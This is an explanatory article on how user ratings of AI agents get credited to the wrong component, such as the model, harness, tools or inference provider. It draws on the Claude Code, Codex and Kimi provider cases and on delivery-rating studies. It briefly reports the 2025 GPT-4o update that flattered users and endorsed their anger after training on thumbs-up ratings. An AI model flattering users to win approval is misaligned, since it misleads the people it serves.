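# Misattributed credit when people rate AI systems built from several components

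## Which parts of an AI system a user's rating covers

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses other software to search the web, write files or pay for things. The person who set the task usually rates the result once, with stars, a thumbs up or down, or a short comment. Companies use these ratings to compare and train language models. But the language model is only one of the agent's components, which are the parts a developer could replace separately, and the user may be reacting to something another component did. Misattribution means counting a rating for or against a component that did not cause what the user reacted to.

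According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the most popular definition of an agent is "agent = model + harness". The harness is the software around the model that sets its prompts, memory, settings and access to tools. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) describe the model alone as having no memory from one call to the next and no ability to act. An account of ratings also needs a third part, the environment in which the agent acts, such as the records of another application, because a user's good or bad experience often starts there. *When Agents Fail* (2026) places this environment outside both the model and the harness.

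### One request, five components

For example, an agent that books travel might consist of a model, a harness, a flight-search tool, a third-party booking service, and an inference provider (a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it). A traveller types, "Book me a flight from Chicago to Lisbon on 14 May, under $900."

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read: standing instructions, the request, stored notes ("prefers aisle seats") and descriptions of the available tools. It sends this to the inference provider.
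2. The inference provider runs the model and returns the output, here a tool call: a short text in a fixed format that names the flight search and gives the route and date.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model sees nothing except its context, so if the harness keeps only the first ten flights, the eleventh might as well not exist.
4. The model picks an $840 flight and a service to buy it from. The harness shows the traveller a confirm button, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for costly or irreversible actions.
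5. The booking service charges the card and issues the ticket, or fails to. The harness passes its reply back, and the model writes a closing message.

The traveller sees the two ends of this and the button in the middle.

| Component | What the traveller sees of it | A fault that stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The wording of the messages, the flight it picked | It put the wrong date in the tool call |
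| Harness | The chat window and the confirm button | It dropped the price limit from a long conversation |
| Flight-search tool | At most a line reading "searching" | It returned a fare that had already sold out |
| Booking service | A name on the receipt, if there is a receipt | It timed out after the traveller confirmed |
| Inference provider | Only the speed of the replies | It cut the context short |

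The bottom row is the least familiar. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists reasons why the same model behaves differently from provider to provider, including quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save money), limits on length and the handling of context. The firm therefore runs the same tests at each provider and compares the results with those from a copy of the model that it hosts itself, which a traveller doesn't have.

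Companies already sell chains like this one. Google's AI Mode now lets people find and book a hotel in one conversation and pay through Google. The hotel or booking platform is still the merchant of record, the company that legally makes the sale, and it handles customer service (Byers, 2026, *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*). For flights, Google sends the buyer to the airline or another site. In *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026), an executive at the consulting firm Cognizant describes the division of labour: "The AI can reason and recommend, however, the system of record has to commit."

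The system of record may also reject the agent's request. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines said it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and possible conflict with federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). If a booking agent is blocked by that ban and reports only that it could not complete the purchase, the airline's policy will look to the traveller like a fault in the agent.

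### Kinds of rating and their two uses

A rating is any human judgement of a result. Stars and thumbs show whether the user liked the result, and perhaps how much, but not why. A written complaint may name a cause, but it may be the wrong one. A choice between two answers shows only which one the user preferred, and any difference between them could have decided it. For example, when an agent offers three itineraries and the traveller picks one, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts the pick as a preference signal, but the traveller may have chosen it for its cheaper fare, which is to the airline's credit.

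Arena, a company that ranks AI systems from public use, collects several of these kinds of rating at once. Its agent service puts approve and disapprove buttons on every turn and uses the last press as the rating for the task. Separately, it searches users' messages for praise and complaints, and counts a task as a success if praise outnumbers complaints. In one week of 2026, its sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, so a single press can cover a lot of work by several components.

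Ratings are used for evaluation, which means deciding which version or component is better, and for preference-based training, which means changing a model so that it produces more of what people rated highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for both. Before releasing an update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, among other measures. It had also used thumbs data as an extra reward in training that version. The update went out on 25 April 2025, flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs reward, had combined to cause this behavior. It had also seen stored memories of the user make the flattery worse in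 some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory is part of the harness, so even in plain chat, a thumbs-up for a warm answer can cover both the model and the harness.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues turn the reactions of people using the coding tool Cursor into rewards for its model, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. They expect agents to take on longer tasks, which would make feedback rarer "but also crisper", since users would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Such feedback would show more clearly whether users got what they wanted, but it would make it harder to tell which component to change, because more components would have contributed to the outcome.

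### How choices become scores

Developers need numbers, and the usual way to get them from choices between pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. Each contestant gets a score, written θ, and the chance that a person prefers B to A depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_B - \theta_A)}}$$

Equal scores give B 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. A program finds the scores using logistic regression, which picks the values that make the actual votes most probable. Arena then multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, only so that they look like chess ratings.

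Each side has a single θ. If people compare two complete booking agents, θ is the score of the whole bundle, and writing a model's name beside it does not make it the model's score. (An extended version of the formula gives each component its own term.)

Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers build a reward model, which is trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. It takes a request and an answer and returns one number, which serves as θ. To train it, the developer gives it pairs of answers from which a person has chosen, and adjusts it until the gap between its two numbers, put through the formula above, predicts those choices well. The reward model can then score new answers without human raters, and the developer updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models are also used for evaluation.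 Arena's *Product Changelog* records a ranking, live since July 2026, that uses reward models based on millions of users' preferences.

A reward model learns only from the data its developer gives it. If those data include the traveller's conversation and the low rating but not the booking service's error code, the model can attribute the rating only to the text of the conversation. It may therefore attribute the low rating to a decent apology.

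### What a rating responds to

In general form, the traveller's rating R is

$$R = f(q_M, q_H, q_T, q_S, q_P;\; c,\; b) + \varepsilon$$

where the five q's stand for the quality of the model, harness, search tool, booking service and inference provider on this task, c for the circumstances, b for the rater's beliefs and ε for chance. Circumstances include facts for which no component is answerable, such as a holiday week with no seat under $900. Beliefs include what the traveller expected and who they think did what.

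Part of this has a counterpart in benchmark research. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits variation in test scores into a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction (some harnesses suit some models better than others) and variation between repeated runs. It has no term for beliefs because its scores are not one person's opinion of which component did what. Variation between runs can be large, so one bad booking is weak evidence about any component. When Wiedmann and colleagues reran identical agent set-ups on four scientific tasks, whether the agent finished changed between runs in 42% of the set-ups.

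Findings differ on how much the harness matters compared with the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared systems across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four harnesses. *How good is your harness?* looked at one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found that picking the best harness gained about as much as picking the best model. Both can be right, because the size of the gap depends on how weak the worst entry is, and including some poor models makes the choice of model look decisive. Arena, which tested 21 pairings of model and harness on coding, reports that the harness can change the cost significantly even where success rates are similar, which a user who pays by the task would also notice. None of these studies measures ratings or the effect of a booking service, but they do show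 that the harness is not a neutral wrapper.

### Two errors and three forms of misattribution

For simplicity, this example assumes that the components' effects on the rating add up. An ordinary booking gets four stars. This time, the booking service fails after the traveller confirms, while every other component works normally. The failure lowers the rating by three stars, so the traveller gives one star.

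If the question was "How good was the AI model?", the traveller has made an error. The model's work deserved a four, but the traveller blamed the model for the service's failure because the bad news came through the model. People with much better information also do this. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* describes engineers who see an agent do something foolish, blame the model and wait for the next version, when the agent only lacked a convention that nobody had written into its instructions, though this is one engineer's impression of colleagues. Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code made a similar mistake in public in April 2026.

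If the question was "How was your booking?", one star is the correct answer. The error comes later, when someone at the company records it as a rating of the model. Informing travellers better would not prevent this error, because the traveller made no mistake. The database holds the same 1 in both cases, so nobody can tell which error occurred unless the company also stores the question.

Either error can produce any of three results:

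- **Blame moves to the wrong component.** The model's record shows minus three and the booking service's shows zero.
- **Praise moves to the wrong component.** The airline happens to be running a sale, the traveller is delighted with the fare, and the model collects five stars. This form probably lasts longer, because few people investigate a five-star rating.
- **One verdict spreads over all of them.** The company enters one star against each of the five components, so a single fault of three stars becomes a total of fifteen. Dividing it equally, at 0.6 each, repairs the total and still leaves every entry wrong.

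It is tempting to spread a system's rating across its components when people rate whole systems but companies want rankings of the parts. In *A Platform for Evaluating and Comparing LLM Agents*, Yekollu, Bohra and colleagues set out to rank both whole agents and their models, frameworks and tools from users' preferences, which requires some method of dividing credit among the components.

If misplaced blame lowers every model's average rating equally, their ranking stays the same. The comparison becomes unfair when one model's users encounter the unreliable booking service more often than another's, either by chance or because their model keeps choosing that service.

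### Shared responsibility

Suppose two booking services offer the same flight at the same price. One fails on 10% of bookings and the other on 2%, and the model always picks the first. Over 1,000 bookings, about 100 fail, of which about 80 would have gone through at the other service. The booking service is responsible for all 100, since it accepted the orders and did not fulfil them. The model is responsible for the 80 that a better choice would have avoided. These counts add up to 180 because one failure can have two necessary causes. A scoring scheme whose shares must add up to 100 therefore has to understate the responsibility of either the service or the model. No one can tell whether a particular failed booking is one of the 80 or one of the other 20.

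How much the choice counts against the model depends on the information, options and instructions it had. If the context held no failure rates, the model had little basis for avoiding the unreliable service. If the harness offered only the first service, the model made no choice, and whoever set up the harness is responsible for the 80. If the unreliable service was $60 cheaper and the traveller had asked for the lowest price, picking it might have been correct even when it failed.

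*The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), by the travel-news site Skift, describes the closest real case to the booking example. Skift tested travel companies' apps inside chatbots. When its testers connected Booking.com, Expedia and Viator to ChatGPT, it first said it could not use them, and did so only after further prompting. Claude used connected apps with little friction. The tests show only how the chatbots behaved at the time, and they involve a chatbot failing to use a service rather than choosing the wrong one, as in the booking example. The difficulty is the same, though, because a tester cannot tell from the outside whether the model ignored the app or the harness failed to put it in the context.

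It can also be unclear which component is to blame for an omission. Suppose the booking service reports success but never issues the ticket, and the agent doesn't check. The harness may be partly at fault, even though the missing check looks like carelessness in the model. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how much it verified, while giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. Their agents were doing astrophysics and genomics, so applying the result to plane tickets is a guess. If it does carry over, much of the blame for the missing check lies with the harness, for lacking such a tool.

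## Cases in which users blamed the model for another component

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude had got worse. Some said it seemed less intelligent, and others said it forgot what it was doing, repeated itself, or used up their subscription allowance too fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced these complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

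On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users still noticed the difference, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

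The second change, on 26 March, was meant to speed up returning to a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of the reasons for its actions. This caused the forgetfulness, and Anthropic believes it also caused the shrinking allowances, since each deletion stopped its servers from reusing text they had already processed. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

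On 16 April, Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

| Dates | Changes in force | Who met them |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | Users who kept the default |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort, deleted reasoning | The same users, plus anyone who came back after an hour |
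| 7–9 April | Deleted reasoning | Anyone who came back after an hour |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | Nobody |
| 16–19 April | Word limits | Users of all three current models |

On 1 April, a programmer who had taken a long lunch might find Claude forgetful, while a colleague who had worked without a break did not. Together, such reports looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The word limits were even harder to spot because they were introduced on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared that week with the one before was seeing the effects of both a new model and new instructions. This is an example of confounding, in which a comparison misleads because one component tends to appear together with another that also affects the rating.

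Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Many of its staff were not using the public build of Claude Code. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that users had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it. The word limits had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic caught them only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests after each removal. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because the older model's score fell too, the new model was not the cause. One person would not notice a drop this small over a few tasks, but the average of many thousands of ratings might show it. A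 company that recorded those ratings under the model's name would have counted the drop against Opus 4.7 in its first four days.

Anthropic also found no fault in its API, which developers can use to call the same models directly, without Claude Code. The trouble therefore had to come from what Claude Code added.

Anthropic was reporting on itself, and blaming the harness protects the reputation of the models it sells to other customers. Some outside evidence fits its account. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, with shallower reasoning. This confirms the symptoms, but a weaker model could also have produced them. InfoQ also reports two complaints missing from Anthropic's account. One user found the word limits still in the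 prompt after their announced removal. Others found that Claude Code was passing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which would mean that some of the people who thought they were getting a weaker model were right.

Reasoning effort is a borderline case. It is a harness setting, since Claude Code chooses the level and sends it with each request. But it changes how long the model thinks, so "less intelligent" was a fair description of what users saw. A low rating from March 2026 is a reasonable judgment of Opus 4.6 at medium effort, but not at high effort. A ratings database that stores only the model's name doesn't show which effort level was rated.

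### One cause or several

In an earlier episode, in August 2025, developers were sharing examples of poor answers from Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that Anthropic was throttling results or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists the API, the chat app and Claude Code among the affected services. The faults were in the infrastructure underneath all three, so comparing Claude Code with the API would not have helped.

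InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration corrupted the output of three models for between four days and about a week. A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. These bugs arose in Anthropic's role as the inference provider for its own models. Someone who saw the same poor answers in Claude Code and through the API could reasonably, but wrongly, have blamed the model.

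Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI investigated, and Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that it had found several smaller causes but no single large one.

| Symptom | What OpenAI found | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched language mid-sentence | A bug in the code that restricts the model's next word, in under 0.25% of sessions | Serving software |
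| Long sessions went badly | Performance fell each time Codex summarised the conversation to make room | Harness |
| Tasks took too long | The model kept retrying with longer time limits | Model |
| Files vanished and reappeared | The model deleted and rebuilt a file when an edit failed | Mostly the model |
| Slightly worse results on some servers | Older hardware performed less well | Inference hardware |

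People who blamed the model were partly right. The team ruled out some other possible causes, including web search and two months of prompt changes. It also noticed that users were connecting more tools to Codex over time, and it recommended simpler set-ups.

Across these investigations, odd and specific complaints, such as an answer that switches to Korean halfway through or an agent that loses its memory after a break, tended to have one cause, because such symptoms have few possible explanations. General complaints that "it got worse" usually had several causes. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*, is a general complaint. Its writer calls two model versions "progressively awful" and says that rival products answer in under 30 seconds what takes Codex five minutes. This is good evidence that Codex was slow for that user but little evidence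 about the model, because switching to a rival product changes the model, the harness and the servers at once.

A company's investigation can also miss faults. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch says he found a harness fault that had shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and reported it in January 2026. Codex was running other programs with different environment settings from the user's, and Fitch says it gave no obvious error when this caused trouble. The fault appeared only in the public release and only on some computers. OpenAI had tested every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty ones, and had found no decline.

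### The same Kimi model at different providers

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any inference provider can run them. When users reported unreliable tool calls from Kimi K2, Moonshot sent the same 4,000 requests to many providers and compared the responses with those from its own API. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* scores each provider in two ways.

Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that fit the format the tool requires. Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's copy of the model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's copy:

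$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here P is the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made. The model's output is partly random, and even Moonshot's own API averaged only 84% when the company reran it. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 80% for this version of the model, Kimi K2 0905. These are some of its results from 15 November 2025:

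| Provider | Tool calls made | Correctly formatted | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Baseline |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72.49% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

When Together hosted the model, 355 of its 1,266 tool calls were malformed. In an AI travel agent, each of those could be a flight search that never ran. The model called tools half as often at Nebius as at Moonshot, and a Nebius user might well conclude that Kimi tends to guess instead of looking things up. A provider can also do well with one model and worse with another. All of DeepInfra's calls had the right format with this version of Kimi, but only 86.91% did with Kimi K2 Thinking, tested the same day.

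vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such gaps arise. vLLM is open-source software for running models. An engineer who ran Moonshot's test on it got 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's API. vLLM was leaving out the text that tells the model its turn has begun, so the model often just continued the conversation in plain prose. It also put stray code into some prompts and threw away usable tool calls whose labels were slightly off. With fixes, mostly to Kimi's own prompt template, the count rose to 1,007.

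But 318 calls still failed, and the model was partly at fault because it sometimes called tools that weren't in the request. Users don't see this on Moonshot's own API, where a component called the Enforcer lets the model call only the tools in the request. Part of the API's 100% result is therefore due to the Enforcer, and developers who credit Kimi for that part are crediting the wrong component.

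Moonshot has since widened the test. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, chosen so that different faults show up in different places:

- **Settings.** This confirms that the provider enforces the required values for temperature and other controls on randomness. It comes first because wrong values were behind many of the early complaints and would spoil every later score.
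- **OCRBench**, on reading text in images, is a five-minute test of whether image handling works at all.
- **MMMU Pro** uses varied pictures to test whether the provider prepares images correctly for the model.
- **AIME 2025**, a set of competition mathematics problems, needs long answers. These expose damage from quantization, and faults in the store of intermediate results, that short answers hide.
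- **The tool-call test** checks when the model calls tools and whether the calls have the right format.
- **SWE-Bench** sets whole programming tasks. It isolates no single fault, but it shows whether small errors add up to failure.

Every provider runs the same model, so one that matches Moonshot on images but falls behind on AIME probably has a problem with long outputs. Moonshot is not neutral, since it sells access to Kimi in competition with the providers it grades. But vLLM's findings support its assessment, and so does a thread on Groq's forum, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*. Users there reported broken Kimi tool calls, and one said that people had stopped using Groq because of them. They were right to blame Groq, whose staff responded by changing the company's own parsing of tool calls.

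### Praise for search and citations

The best evidence of misplaced praise comes from votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that could search the web, and added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. This adds a term, βd, to the gap between the two models' scores, where d is answer B's lead over answer A on a feature, such as the number of citations, and β is how strongly that lead is associated with winning votes.

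The researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim in a sample of about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In an otherwise even match, a one-unit lead in either kind of citation, on the study's standardised scale, would give a response about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

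This is a correlation, and answers with more citations may be better in other ways. No one tested the effect by adding useless links at random. If voters do reward citations without opening them, a search tool that returns more pages can earn votes for the model. The amount of searching does seem to matter. The model sonar-pro won 63.9% of its contests when set to use many search results and 57.6% at the medium setting, although two versions of GPT-4o showed no significant gap.

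A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to showing that people praised the wrong component. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat service, and hid the citations. Across 544 comparisons, voters rated the two versions about equally overall, but favoured the one with search on factual questions. People on that service usually assume that a model is answering from memory, so some voters probably credited the model with knowing what the search tool had found.

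### Experiments on blame

Few experiments have tested how often users blame the wrong component, and none seems to have made one component of an agent fail and then asked users which one was at fault.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the closest study. Participants read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. A language model plans a series of bank hacks, and a separate "agentic tool" carries them out. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and the user's at 28. When the user had ordered the hacking, the tool and the model scored about the same, and the user scored 93. If this carried over to a failed booking, people would blame the booking tool a little more than the model, the reverse of what happened with Claude Code. But the story is about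 a crime, not a malfunction, and it told participants exactly which part did what, which real users seldom know.

Many users do not know that other parties are involved. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 237 people about Amazon's voice assistant, which also runs "skills" made by other companies. It found that 62% of respondents thought Amazon had programmed everything Alexa says. The researchers then explained third-party skills and played recordings of Alexa in use. Only a third of respondents recognised that another company had made a baseball-score skill, and only 22% of frequent users did. Alexa spoke in the same voice throughout, much as a booking agent reports its own mistakes and an airline's in the same prose. Most participants were students or experienced online survey-takers, so the general public might do worse.

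Atefi, Truelove and colleagues (2020), in *Examining User Reviews of Conversational Systems*, read 1,000 one- and two-star reviews of Alexa skills. Just over a quarter were mainly about trouble connecting to a device, such as a light bulb, or to another online service. A command to a light bulb may pass through Amazon's server and the manufacturer's before it reaches the bulb, and the skill receives the low rating whichever of them fails.

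*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) found that users also tended to blame themselves when their request had been ambiguous. The paper cites an experiment by Mahmood and colleagues in which people thought a simulated shopping assistant was more intelligent and likeable when it accepted blame and apologised than when it shifted the blame. Ratings may therefore be inaccurate, because an agent that truthfully says "the airline's system failed" may score worse than one that apologises for a fault it didn't cause.

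Newer studies of AI systems mostly cover how people divide blame among broader parties, such as companies and users, rather than among a system's components. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants blamed the programmer, and the more experienced participants often blamed the user's prompting. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) divided responsibility for manipulative chatbots among the company, the model and the users. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) covers agent failures, but its questions are about how serious a failure was, how easy it was to notice and whether the person would delegate again. These studies don't show whether users can tell a bad model from a bad harness.

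### Signs that the model may not be at fault

Complaints confined to one product are the clearest sign that a component other than the model is at fault. If people dislike a model in Claude Code but are happy with the same model through the API, the harness is the first thing to check. Complaints across several products are weaker evidence that the model is at fault, because products that share servers can all have problems at once, as happened in August 2025.

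Complaints confined to one provider suggest a problem with how that provider runs the model. This is easy to check for open-weight models such as Kimi, which many companies serve, and much harder for a model that only its developer runs.

Low ratings that cluster around one software version or date can also help identify the cause. A released model's weights do not change by themselves, so if ratings drop suddenly without a new model release, something else has probably changed. A gradual decline is harder to interpret. For example, Codex users were having sessions with more summaries and connecting more tools, and either change could lower ratings without any new fault.

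These clusters are easy to miss in an average. The deletion bug affected only people who returned to an idle session, so a chart of all Claude Code ratings would have diluted its effect. Charting resumed sessions separately might have revealed it within days. Sorting ratings by date would not have separated the effect of the 16 April word limits from that of Opus 4.7, because the two arrived together. To do that, Anthropic had to remove the word-limit instruction while keeping the model. Randomly assigning the word limits to some sessions could also have separated the two effects, using users' ratings.

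## How much delivery and prices move ratings of products and sellers

In online shopping, one rating also reflects the work of several parties. One firm makes a kettle, another sells it, a courier delivers it, and a platform takes the order and collects the rating. The platform records when each parcel was due and when it arrived, so researchers can measure how much the courier's work affects the kettle's rating.

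In *Please Arrive On Time*, Nozari and Alavi (2026) analyzed more than 11 million purchases by 500,000 customers of a large e-commerce platform. Late delivery lowered a product's rating by 0.4 on average, and by as much as 0.6 in some categories. Early delivery also lowered it, by 0.2 on average and by as much as 0.5. Customers were also more likely to leave a rating if the parcel came on the wrong day.

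Late delivery lowers a product's average by less than 0.4 stars because only some of its parcels are late. Suppose two identical kettles would each average 4.5 stars if every parcel came on time. If 5% of one kettle's raters and 30% of the other's receive theirs late, the averages are 4.48 and 4.38. More reviews would reduce the random error in each average but wouldn't remove this gap, because the second kettle would still have the worse courier.

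### Separating the delay from everything else

Late orders differ from punctual ones in other ways. They may go to remote addresses, contain bulky goods or fall in the weeks before a holiday, and any of these could go with lower ratings whatever the courier did. A common remedy is matching, which pairs each late order with a punctual one that resembles it. Nozari and Alavi's groups were too unbalanced for matching to work well, so they used an R-learner, a method that works on the errors of two machine-learning predictions:

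1. One model predicts each order's rating from the recorded facts about the order, leaving out whether it came late.
2. A second model uses the same facts to predict the chance that the order would come late.
3. The researchers subtract both predictions from what happened.
4. A program looks for the effect of lateness that best explains the errors in the ratings by the errors in the lateness.

In symbols, for order *i*,

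$$Y_i - m(X_i) \approx \tau(X_i)\,[W_i - e(X_i)]$$

where Y is the rating, X the recorded facts, m the predicted rating, W is 1 for a late order and 0 for a punctual one, e is the predicted chance of lateness, and τ is the effect the researchers want. Take an order with a predicted rating of 4.4 and a 10% chance of coming late. It comes late and gets four stars. The rating is 0.4 below its prediction and the lateness 0.9 above, so this order by itself suggests an effect of about −0.44. One order is worth almost nothing, but the program fits τ to all of them at once. Since τ can vary with X, the method can also estimate a separate effect for each kind of product.

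The R-learner can adjust only for what the platform recorded. A careless seller may post parcels late and also pack them badly. If nothing in the records reflects the carelessness, the method will attribute the effect of a dented kettle on the rating to the late delivery.

The study's data don't show whether customers who take off a star after a late delivery think less of the kettle itself. In an announcement of the study by the university's Tippie College of Business (2026), the researchers say they had not expected delivery to change how people saw the product. But a customer who knows the courier was late may still lower the product's rating because there is no other place to record the complaint. The rating is a poor measure of the kettle in either case, but the customer is mistaken about the kettle only if they blame it for the delay.

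### Why early delivery might lower a rating

Lower ratings for early deliveries are harder to explain than lower ratings for late ones, and people do not always dislike early arrival. On one food delivery platform, customers were more likely to order again from the same restaurant when the food came earlier than estimated. This suggests that they were pleased, though a repeat order is not a rating.

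Nozari and Alavi suggest that customers use the wait for a delivery to persuade themselves that the purchase was a good idea. On this account, when a parcel due on Friday arrives on Thursday, customers have less time to do this, and their remaining unease lowers the rating. Experienced buyers of food and drink were an exception, giving slightly higher ratings after early delivery. This fits the explanation, because people who reorder the same coffee don't need to persuade themselves. But purchase records don't measure unease, so the explanation is a guess.

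Early delivery may have lowered the average rating by changing who rated. The results show that it brought in more raters, and the extra raters may simply be less enthusiastic people. Imagine 100 keen customers who always rate and average 4.6, and 100 quieter ones who would average 4.2 but rate only when something about the delivery catches their attention. If every parcel comes on time, the average is 4.6. If every parcel comes early, all 200 rate and the average falls to 4.4, even though nobody has given a lower rating than they otherwise would. An R-learner does not by itself prevent this, because it adjusts for recorded differences between orders, and much of what prompts a quiet customer to rate is unrecorded. One way to check would be to look only at customers who rate nearly everything they buy. If early delivery still lowered their average by 0.2, the quieter customers could not be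 the explanation.

"Early" may also mean different things on different marketplaces. If a platform promises delivery in three weeks and usually takes two, an early parcel is a fast one. A customer who is promised Friday and gets the parcel on Thursday gains a day but may not be home to receive it. The rating question also matters, because delivery speed can count towards a rating of the whole purchase but strictly shouldn't count towards a rating of the product. This could explain why early delivery would raise purchase ratings and leave product ratings unchanged, but not why it would lower product ratings.

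Order value and freight cost could strengthen or weaken the effect of early delivery on ratings. A customer who paid a lot for freight may consider an early arrival money well spent, while one who paid nothing may hardly notice it. When an order is expensive, early arrival ends the customer's worry about it sooner, but perhaps also leaves less time to get used to the price. Both variables can also confound the comparison. If expensive orders go by better couriers, early parcels will tend to contain better goods, and a researcher who ignores what customers paid will credit the courier with the quality of the goods.

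The mix of raters seems the most likely explanation, because it doesn't require anyone to dislike an early parcel. But an average fall of 0.2 can't show which explanation is right. We can be fairly confident that late delivery lowers ratings, but not about whether early delivery raises or lowers them.

The wait for a parcel also has two parts: processing, before the seller hands it over, and shipping, after. Customers may punish slow processing more than slow shipping if they think the seller controls only processing. That would be sensible, because sellers usually do control processing time. But processing comes first, and early delays may matter less to customers. On one large Chinese delivery network, customers lowered their delivery ratings less for idle time early in a parcel's journey than for idle time late in it.

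Even if customers did punish slow processing more, that would not show who they thought controlled the delay. A parcel that doesn't move for three days may look neglected even to someone who doesn't know who has it. Studies that ask customers whom they blame test this better.

### From a courier's delay to a seller's sales

Some marketplaces let customers rate delivery separately. On Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, later shoppers can take those ratings into account. Deshpande and Pendem studied over 15 million Tmall orders in *Logistics Performance, Ratings, and Its Impact on Customer Purchasing Behavior and Sales*.

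Many customers never post a logistics rating, and those who do may not be typical. Deshpande and Pendem therefore used a Heckman model, which has one equation for whether a customer posts a rating and another for the score. The model allows unobserved factors that affect posting to be correlated with those that affect the score, so it can correct for the bias if annoyed customers are more likely to post. The correction depends on how accurate the model's assumptions about these factors are. It is most convincing when the researchers have a variable that affects whether customers post but not the score they would give.

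Customers who had paid for or chosen one-day or two-day delivery gave lower logistics ratings when the parcel missed its expected date. Customers with no promised date also gave lower ratings when delivery took longer than two days, so they seem to have expected it within two days anyway.

In the second half of the study, Deshpande and Pendem modeled how logistics ratings affect the chance that later shoppers buy, then used the model to estimate how faster delivery would affect sales. About 35% of orders took three days. They estimated that cutting all of these to two days would raise the average daily sales of the platform's independent sellers by 13.3%. This figure comes from the fitted model, not from an actual speed-up. It also assumes that every three-day order on the platform gets faster at once, so a single seller who switched courier should not expect that increase.

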